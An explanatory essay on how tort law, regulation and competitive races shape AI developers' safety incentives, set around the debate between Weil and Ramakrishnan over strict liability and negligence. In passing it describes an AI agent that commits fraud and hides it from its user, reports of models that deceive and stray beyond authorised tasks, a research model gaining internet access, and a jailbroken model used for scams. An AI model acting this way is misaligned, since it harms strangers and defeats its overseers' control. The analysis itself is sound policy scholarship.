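# Law, incentives and the accountability of AI developers

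## How can law change what a company does?

An AI developer is a company that trains an artificial intelligence model, whether or not it also sells the finished service. Its managers decide how long to test a model, which safeguards to build and when to release it, and some of the consequences fall on people who have never dealt with the company. The company earns the revenue if a release goes well, but others may bear much of the loss if it goes badly. Economists and legal scholars studied this problem for decades in cars, factories and drugs, and in the last few years they have turned to AI, mostly in the United States. Their remedies include lawsuits after harm, safety rules to prevent it, insurance, disclosure duties and fines. Lawsuits are the oldest of these, and much of the theory developed around them.

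### Costs that fall on strangers

Economists call a cost or benefit of an activity an externality when it falls on people who are not party to the transaction. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that fraudulent emails and identity theft are the easiest way to do this, and hides them so well that even a careful user would not notice. The user collects the income and the developer collects its fee. The loss falls on the people whose identities the agent stole, who bought nothing from either of them.

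Customers harmed by a company have some influence over it because they can leave, but strangers don't, so a company that looks only to its profits will spend too little on protecting them. In principle, strangers could pay the company to be careful. Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) gives the standard example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of damage that a $100 filter would prevent. The neighbours would gain by buying the factory a filter. Shavell explains that such bargains often fail because the victims may be too many to organise, may not know they are at risk, and often cannot tell in advance who will injure them. The future victims of Weil's agent have all three problems.

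### Turning the loss into a cost

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. It covers most civil wrongs other than breaking a contract: car crashes, punches, medical malpractice, defective products. An injurer who loses pays damages, normally a sum equal to the harm.

The prospect of paying damages can change what a company does before any harm occurs. A company that sees a 1 in 100 chance of a $500 million judgment faces an expected cost of $5 million, so it has a reason to spend money now to reduce that cost. This is why *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts tort law as both a response to harm and a way of preventing it. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil told the podcast host Daniel Filan that tort law works best on concentrated harms. In his example, a pedestrian can sue the driver who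 hit her, but she can't sensibly sue every driver whose exhaust she breathes, so a gasoline tax works better for pollution.

The liability rule affects how much of the harm a company expects to pay for. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Negligence is the usual rule in American law, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. State courts have not yet settled whether an AI model is a "product" and therefore subject to the special rules on defective goods.

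### The Hand test

Courts deciding negligence cases need a way to judge how much care is reasonable, and the best-known one comes from a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with other barges tied outside it. A tug's crew adjusted its lines while moving barges, and the group broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge, and it sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

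In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, a party that omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand held that, in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, so it had to bear part of the loss.

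Hand did not assign numbers to the letters in his formula. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so anyone who does assign numbers has to compare B with the expected loss that the precaution would prevent.

### One precaution under three rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm to strangers. For $2 million, it can run more tests and add safeguards that cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, falls from $5 million to $1 million. The precautions cost $2 million and prevent $4 million of expected harm, so they pass Hand's test, and a court with these figures would call the developer careless for leaving them out.

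| Rule | Firm's expected cost without the precaution | Firm's expected cost with it | What a profit-maximising firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | Leaves it out |
| Negligence | $5 million | $2 million | Takes it |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $3 million | Takes it |

In a simple example, a firm can spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the expected harm to strangers from $5 million to $1 million. With no liability, the firm saves the $2 million and strangers bear the $5 million in expected harm. Under negligence, it can avoid all liability by taking the precaution, so it compares $5 million in expected liability with the $2 million precaution. Under strict liability, it pays for accidents whether or not it takes the precaution, so it compares $5 million with the $2 million precaution plus the remaining $1 million of expected harm. This is also the comparison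 for society as a whole.

The result holds generally, and Shavell's survey credits the proof to a 1973 article by J. P. Brown. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A strictly liable firm minimises that sum. A firm liable only for negligence chooses the same x if the court sets the standard of care there, because spending less would expose it to full damages and spending more would gain it nothing.

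That proviso is hard for a court to meet. Under strict liability, a judge or jury only has to measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also find out what the firm did and decide what it should have done, and the standard leaves out any precaution they cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. It is probably no easier for a court to see how hard a developer's staff looked for bad behaviour in a model before releasing it.

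### Care and activity

The example assumed that the firm would release the model. A company's level of care is how many precautions it takes while doing something risky, and its level of activity is how much of the risky thing it does at all. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules affect activity levels differently. Even a careful driver has some chance of hitting a pedestrian on every trip. Under negligence he pays for none of those accidents, so he will drive even for trivial reasons, whereas under strict liability he pays for all of them and drives only when the trip is worth the risk. When the injurer sells something, the liability rule affects the price. Taxi fares under negligence leave out the cost of accidents that careful drivers still cause, so passengers buy too many rides.

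The same thing happens to the developer if it can release a series of models like the one above, each earning $2.5 million before any spending on safety. Under negligence, each release costs it $2 million in precautions and leaves a profit of $500,000, so it releases them all. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the $1 million expected loss to strangers, which raises the cost to $3 million. It would lose $500,000 on each release, so it releases none. The expected loss to strangers is twice the developer's profit under negligence, so on these figures the world is better off without the models. But the figures assume that nobody outside the company gains from them. That is a very large assumption for AI, and it is one of the points scholars dispute when they discuss which rule suits AI developers.

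Courts applying negligence seldom ask whether someone should have undertaken an activity at all. When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, Weil points out, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to take the same narrow approach to AI, though Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a dangerous model as itself a failure of care.

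### Deterrence or justice

Leaving aside how much of the activity the firm does, strict liability and negligence have the same effect in this example, since both make the firm take the precaution. If the accident happens anyway (the 0.2% case), the company must compensate the victims under strict liability but owes them nothing under negligence, because it was careful.

An economist can treat this as a question about who should carry insurance. Other scholars treat it as a question about the purpose of tort law, which they think is to make a wrongdoer answer to the particular person wronged. On this view, which philosophers of law call corrective justice, any effect on other companies' future conduct is secondary. Ramakrishnan thinks that justice between the two parties is at the core of tort doctrine, but he argues about AI mostly in terms of preventing harm and providing benefits. He reasons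 that preventing something like a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than fairness between two litigants. He adds that legal doctrine and ordinary moral thought are both divided over whether justice requires proof of fault, and that a liability rule can itself wrong outsiders, for instance by keeping useful defensive tools off the market.

His argument from scale is persuasive for catastrophes. It is weaker for the suits that families have brought over chatbots that allegedly encouraged a suicide, because those cases have an identifiable victim and a defendant able to pay.

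### Lawsuits or rules made in advance

The state can also regulate companies before anything goes wrong, through testing duties, audits, licences and other rules. Lawyers call this ex ante regulation. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that affect whether lawsuits control a risk better than rules do, and all four are in dispute for AI.

Much depends on who knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability has the advantage, because it lets the company choose its own precautions. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) describes a mathematical model in which the regulator cannot tell one firm's circumstances from another's. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Weil told Filan that developers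 have most of the expertise on AI, but also that even the leading ones do not know how to build safe systems.

Liability is also a weaker incentive when the injurer cannot pay. A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so in the example above a firm worth less than about $250 million would do better to skip the precaution, even under strict liability. For AI, the dispute is over how large the harms might be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that for firms with considerable assets this limit matters only in large catastrophes, which many people fear AI could cause.

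An injurer may also escape suit because the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. If victims won compensation less than half the time, the strictly liable firm in the example would again skip the precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, warn that the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that AI helped write the malware. Ramakrishnan notes, however, that a developer can log the use of a model it runs on its own servers, and that courts often relax the proof of causation when victims would otherwise have no remedy.

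The last factor is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only when someone has suffered harm, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has, as Shavell (2012) stresses in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. This favours liability where accidents are rare. For AI, the dispute is over who bears the expense. *Mapping AI Policy* points out that developers first bear the cost of complying with rules and usually pass it on to consumers, while victims bear the harm and must then seek compensation through proceedings that may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

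Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident and that regulation suits major hazards to health and the environment, which is roughly how the law already divides them. AI can cause both kinds of harm. For example, a chatbot giving one user dangerous medical advice resembles the typical accident, while a model helping someone make a pathogen is closer to a major hazard such as toxic waste.

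In his 1983 model, a society usually does best to use both regulation and liability. A legal minimum constrains firms that the threat of a lawsuit barely affects, and that threat pushes riskier firms to exceed the minimum. The state can then set the minimum lower than it would if it relied on regulation alone. Liability adds nothing only when the threat of a lawsuit is very weak.

Most scholars debating AI also want a mixture, but they disagree about which part should matter most. Weil would rely mainly on liability, and accepts safety rules so long as they do not displace the right to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff have more confidence in compulsory reporting, which would at least produce data about what goes wrong. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best tort rule but still calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", because the threat of lawsuits can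 discourage a company from investigating the dangers of its models.

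## Why would an AI developer take less care than society wants?

Testing a finished model for another month costs an AI developer salaries and computing time. The delay may also lose it market share to less cautious rivals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who face a smaller chance of harm. Lawsuits correct this imbalance only to the extent that victims can trace the harm to the developer, prove their case and collect damages.

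### Gains and losses that pass the developer by

Developers also struggle to make money from safety discoveries. Suppose a developer finds a better way to catch models that deceive their users. If it publishes the method, rivals get it for nothing, and if it keeps the method secret, their models stay as dangerous as before. Either way, the developer collects only part of what the discovery is worth, so it has too little reason to look for one. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls this a public goods problem and separates it from the harm to third parties that he wants liability to correct. His remedies for the public goods problem are prizes, subsidies and government research.

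A developer may also spend too little on safety when it sells access to its model to deployers, the companies that build products on it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such errors, and each bargains with the developer over its fee. The developer may underinvest because it recovers, through these fees, only part of the extra profit that a safer model brings the agencies. Competition generally leads the agencies themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The paper covers only ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes. For these errors, a legal minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may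 drive the developer out of the market.

A developer also doesn't capture all the good its model does, which can make it too cautious. Ramakrishnan's example is models that help doctors diagnose illness, which may be worth far more to patients than the developer earns from them. The release in the earlier example earned its developer $2.5 million and cost $3 million, including harm to strangers. If outsiders also gain $1 million that they don't pay for, the release is worth making, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would hold it back. Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue against strict liability, while Weil would subsidize the benefits and still charge for the harm.

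Benefits that developers aren't paid for are mainly a reason to release more models. They justify less testing only when testing delays those benefits or makes the model less useful, so a cheap precaution that does neither is still worth taking.

### Too fast even without a rival

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a powerful technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If it does come, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Waiting is therefore valuable, because a sector that has not yet switched cannot get stuck. Society does best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest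 and add the others as a disaster becomes less likely.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to bring it to every sector, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60.

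The better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows with its power, while a high growth rate makes the loss from a short delay small compared with the long-run gain. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

Private firms in the model switch too early because they count only the damage that would fall on them. They may also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so a sector that ought to wait may switch first. These results don't depend on a race between firms, since the model has a single firm in each sector.

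A tax on using the new technology can correct the timing of its adoption if the tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. If the damage would be four times a sector's output and the firm would bear half of it, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives a tax of about 71% of the sector's output, using the example's starting figures and 2.6% growth in the new technology. The tax shrinks towards zero as years pass without a disaster. A uniform tax cannot change the order in which sectors switch, so Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

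The 40-year and 60-year figures depend heavily on guesses about the risk. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how few sectors use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, adopting it slowly also delays learning about the danger.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Competition also pushes developers to take less care, and would do so even if they feared the disaster as much as everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability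 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it expects to gain εse/μ. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, so it also expects to lose ε/n. Teams keep lowering safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they take every precaution.

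The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ = 1. At that value, the largest possible lead in skill is worth exactly as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
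| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more to the outcome. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to improve its chance of winning. If everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up would not want to overtake it. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its advantage in skill, and e the fraction of the outcome's value that a team loses if its rival wins. To draw level, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level of s − Δ. This is no better for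 it than letting the leader win when s − Δ = (1 − e)s, that is, when s = Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses less safety when its advantage is smaller.

The teams in this model race once for a single prize and choose their level of safety once. Actual developers release one AI system after another and can watch each other between releases. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also point out that the first company into a market often does worse than a later one, which can copy its research. In such markets, speed is worth less, so developers have less reason to cut safety to get ahead.

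The complaints in several suits over suicides describe a trade-off similar to the one in the model. Ramakrishnan reports that they allege OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. These allegations would still have to be proved in court.

### When rivals hold back

Askell and colleagues treat care as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each gains by cutting corners. For example, two developers might each get 8 if both are careful and 2 if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 10 and the careful one gets 0. Each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both cut corners and get 2. If fines or lawsuits reduce the 10 to 7, care becomes the better choice for any developer that thinks its rival is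 more than two-thirds likely to be careful.

The example shows trust in the other side and a small reward for betraying it, two of the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think help companies cooperate. The others are a large gain when everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, and a bad result for all when nobody is. They think drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make it expensive for them to sell unsafe products. Self-regulation has a mixed record. They say the American nuclear industry's inspection body has been more successful than a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because a government regulator backs it with sanctions.

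Two firms that care only about profit can also restrain each other without outside help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change how fast they develop their technology at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable but mutual restraint is, and a leader that gets too far ahead pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

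Secrecy makes things worse here, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more from cheating. Information helps here because firms can react to it, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the incentives in a race among three developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Each decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. One more month of delay postpones a little of a developer's income and lowers its odds of becoming the market leader, and the developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It therefore accepts the month only if the delay would remove at least 8.3 percentage points of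 cumulative hazard, a measure of total danger over the period. Of this, 0.25 points come from postponed income, 0.5 from ignoring the rivals' share of the danger and 7.5 from the contest for the lead. If the three chose one common speed to maximise their joint profits, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

In Gan's main scenario, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. At the common speed, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at that speed, so the figures are not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. To take 69 months, developers would have to spend only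 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to stopping. If the delay can be at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

### What the companies have done

Most of these models assume that companies want only profit. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, use this assumption as a worst case but find it implausible, because companies consist of people who mostly prefer not to hurt anyone. They also warn that treating companies as purely selfish can help make them so.

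Even a selfish company has a reputation to protect. Ramakrishnan cites empirical research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose. But this deterrent works only when the public finds out what happened, and customers find it hard to judge a model's safety for themselves.

In 2026 OpenAI slowed some of its work for the sake of safety. Reuters, following the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a successor in November. Axios had already reported a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training in August, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) OpenAI described another,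 from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

These decisions are evidence against OpenAI always choosing speed. They are weaker evidence of its motives, because self-interest could also explain them. The Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks, and customers don't want a model with those faults. The September pause came only after something had gone wrong. A better test of motive would be how OpenAI handles a model that customers want to buy but that mainly endangers other people.

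Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, came closer to that case in the spring of 2026. Ramakrishnan describes how it first gave a powerful new model only to selected parties, including some that run critical infrastructure, and released it more widely later. The worry was that the model could be used for hacking, which can harm people who aren't customers. Anthropic delayed sales to most buyers, but it also avoided the risk of supplying the tool for a high-profile attack.

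Employees can put pressure on a careless developer by leaving. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September 2026 that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. The resignations show that some well-informed insiders thought the companies were taking too little care, but not what most of the staff think or whether either company changed course as a result. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers, which would put pressure on the companies but could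 also leave fewer people inside to object.

Anthropic has also changed who can give its managers orders. According to Fortune's account of its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders hold one share, through a holding company, that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

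Under this structure, ordinary shareholders cannot force the managers to put profit first, but the managers do not have to put anything else first, and the people a model might harm have no vote. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

Good motives would not necessarily end the race either. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team cuts its precautions because it would dislike seeing a rival win, whatever its reason. A developer that sincerely believes its rivals are less responsible has a high e, the model's measure of this dislike, and cuts its precautions further than one that doesn't care who wins.

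### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Both selfish and conscientious companies could want a slowdown that binds everyone, since none would fall behind. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

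Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete. As Askell and colleagues observe, a price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it. The law deliberately stops them from agreeing to end it, because customers gain. An agreement to develop AI more slowly can look like a cartel, because customers wait longer for better products while developers avoid expensive competition. Gan's common speed maximises the developers' joint profits without accounting for what customers lose, so a cartel would choose it too.

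A safety motive is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on competitive bidding among engineers, who had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The subscribers have to show an agreement, because competitors who separately reach the same decision do not break the rule against such agreements. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from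 regulators. Weil had suggested in 2024 that exemptions might be warranted to calm an arms race.

Joint safety research carries less legal risk than a joint slowdown, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends it as a way out of a race to the bottom. A developer may also slow down alone, or lobby for a law that slows everyone. But in Gan's model, restraint by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. A voluntary agreement to slow down together would not hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up again. To make it hold, the companies would have to police it, which would make it look even more like a cartel.

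The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, avoids the problem by not limiting speed. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Gan estimates that, without a speed limit, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54% if all three developers spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the developers would respond by racing faster.

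## Should a developer pay for every harm, or only when it was careless?

The White House accord commits its signatories to safety controls, but it does not settle who pays when a model hurts someone. In the United States, tort law mostly decides that, for now mainly through negligence law. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts and legislatures should make developers strictly liable.

Weil argues that companies that build frontier models should face strict liability. He makes the case in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*; first circulated in 2024 as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*) and in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*. Ramakrishnan responds to both papers and defends negligence.

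Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree less than the labels imply. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, his rule would cover foreseeable harms that arise from the inherent dangers of building powerful systems nobody understands, but not every accident in which a chatbot played some part. Ramakrishnan would let some victims win a negligence case with no evidence of carelessness except the model's behaviour.

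### Can a court condemn the release itself?

In the earlier example, the developer took the sensible precaution and then released the model. Weil thinks a court applying negligence would not find the developer at fault, even though the remaining danger to strangers outweighed the profit.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. Judges have treated comparable decisions to go ahead with an activity as careless in themselves. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a British case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid remarked that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others, they should not play there at all.

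Judges sometimes keep a jury from deciding whether a defendant should have undertaken an activity at all, often out of deference to social custom. Ramakrishnan argues that custom, which allows a driver to take the scenic route to the shops, does not allow a company to release a system that might turn dangerous in ways it can't predict. American juries also get very general instructions about what a reasonably careful person would do, with no mention of the economist's distinction between care and activity. He expects them to have little patience with a company that says it could not have prevented its model's behaviour. In the cases he examined, no AI developer had tried this defence, and each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

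He is probably right about the most reckless releases. But "too harmful for anyone to use" is a very strict test, and a general-purpose model that helps millions of people will rarely meet it, even if it does somewhat more harm than good. In the example, the release cost only half a million dollars more than it earned, counting the expected loss to strangers. A strictly liable developer would calculate this itself and hold the model back, while under negligence a jury would have to detect the difference after an accident.

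### Dangers nobody knew how to prevent

Weil worries about the defence that developers do use, which is that they took reasonable precautions. He imagines OpenAI putting GPT-5 through all the standard tests and safeguards before release. Someone then jailbreaks the model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung note in Lawfare that courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to match their rivals' precautions than to exceed them.

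Weil thinks the main drawback of negligence liability is that it discourages safety research. The developer in the earlier example has cut the chance of a $500 million harm to 0.2%, which leaves an expected loss of $1 million per release. Suppose its models earn enough to be worth releasing under either rule, and it could spend $3 million looking for a technique that would halve the remaining risk. Over ten releases, the technique would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5 million. A strictly liable developer would fund the research, because it would otherwise have to pay that $5 million itself. A developer that is liable only for negligence, and already meets the standard, would not pay for those accidents, so the research would save it nothing. Finding the technique could even leave it worse off, because courts might then expect it to use the technique.

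A court could in principle find a developer careless for not doing the research, but it would need some idea of what the research would have found. According to Weil, the *Lawfare* article conceded that only strict liability gives developers an incentive to do such research.

Ramakrishnan's main concession to victims deals with a different problem, the cost of proving carelessness. Several lawsuits allege that a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself, and one alleges that it fed a disturbed man's delusions about his mother until he killed her. Families in such cases could probably find evidence of carelessness in the company's files, but the search costs money and lowers what they can get in a settlement. Under what Ramakrishnan calls a behavioural malfunction doctrine, if a model plainly malfunctioned, the jury could infer that the developer was careless without further proof. In a stronger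 version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it was careful.

Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, as behaviour that violates society's clear expectations of safety, or as behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. Existing law already allows a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

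This would bring the two scholars close to agreement on the suicide cases. It would do little about the jailbroken GPT-5, where a criminal defeated safeguards as good as anyone's. And because a careful developer could still win in court, it would not give developers Weil's incentive to search for better precautions.

### Proving what the careless step caused

A victim suing for negligence must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a model gives a user dangerous medical advice, and the evidence shows that the developer skipped a month of testing. The user still has to show that the extra month would have exposed the fault and led the company to fix it or hold the model back. Nobody can trace a model's bad answer back to a missing test, and Weil concludes that many deserving claims would fail at this point. Under strict liability, the user would have to prove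 only that the model caused the injury.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts often ease this burden. When a manufacturer fails to print a warning, some courts presume that the customer would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The case Ramakrishnan cites that is most generous to plaintiffs is *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain did not turn back for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court ordered full damages, though it was far from clear that a rescue could have succeeded.

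He also suspects that strict liability could backfire. Judges are most lenient about causation when the defendant has behaved badly. If a model may or may not have helped a hacker attack a power station, strong evidence that the developer was careless could persuade a judge to let a jury hear the victims' case. Under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, judges might dismiss more of these cases. He calls this speculative, and a lawyer could easily avoid the problem by presenting evidence of carelessness anyway.

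The precedents are good evidence that negligence suits are not hopeless. But someone deciding whether to sue cannot know how lenient the judge will be, and may therefore settle for little. Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning about settlements to justify his malfunction doctrine.

### Benefits the developer isn't paid for

Ramakrishnan's strongest argument concerns the good that models do. His example is a chatbot that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people ask so they can avoid an overdose, but a few may want to overdose. The developer can train the model to answer freely or to refuse.

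In a hypothetical case, a million chatbot answers are worth $5 million to users and their families, earn the developer $100,000, and lead to $1 million of harm when someone misuses one. Society gains $4 million if the chatbot answers. A strictly liable developer loses $900,000, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that saw these figures would find the answers justified, so the developer would owe nothing and would let the chatbot answer.

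Shavell (2018), whom Ramakrishnan quotes, argues that benefits to outsiders are a reason to combine strict liability with subsidies, not to prefer negligence. Weil agrees, calling the protection that negligence gives developers a poorly targeted hidden subsidy and noting that Congress already spends billions of dollars on open subsidies.

But a subsidy would change the developer's choice only if it paid more than 90 cents for each answer. If the government gives the developer $10 million whether or not the chatbot answers, the developer still does $900,000 better by refusing. As Ramakrishnan points out, an agency would need to set payments for particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to create such an agency soon. This is a problem for Weil, who argues against safety regulation partly because officials understand frontier AI much less well than the companies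 do. Officials who can't write good safety rules would probably also struggle to set the right payment for each kind of answer.

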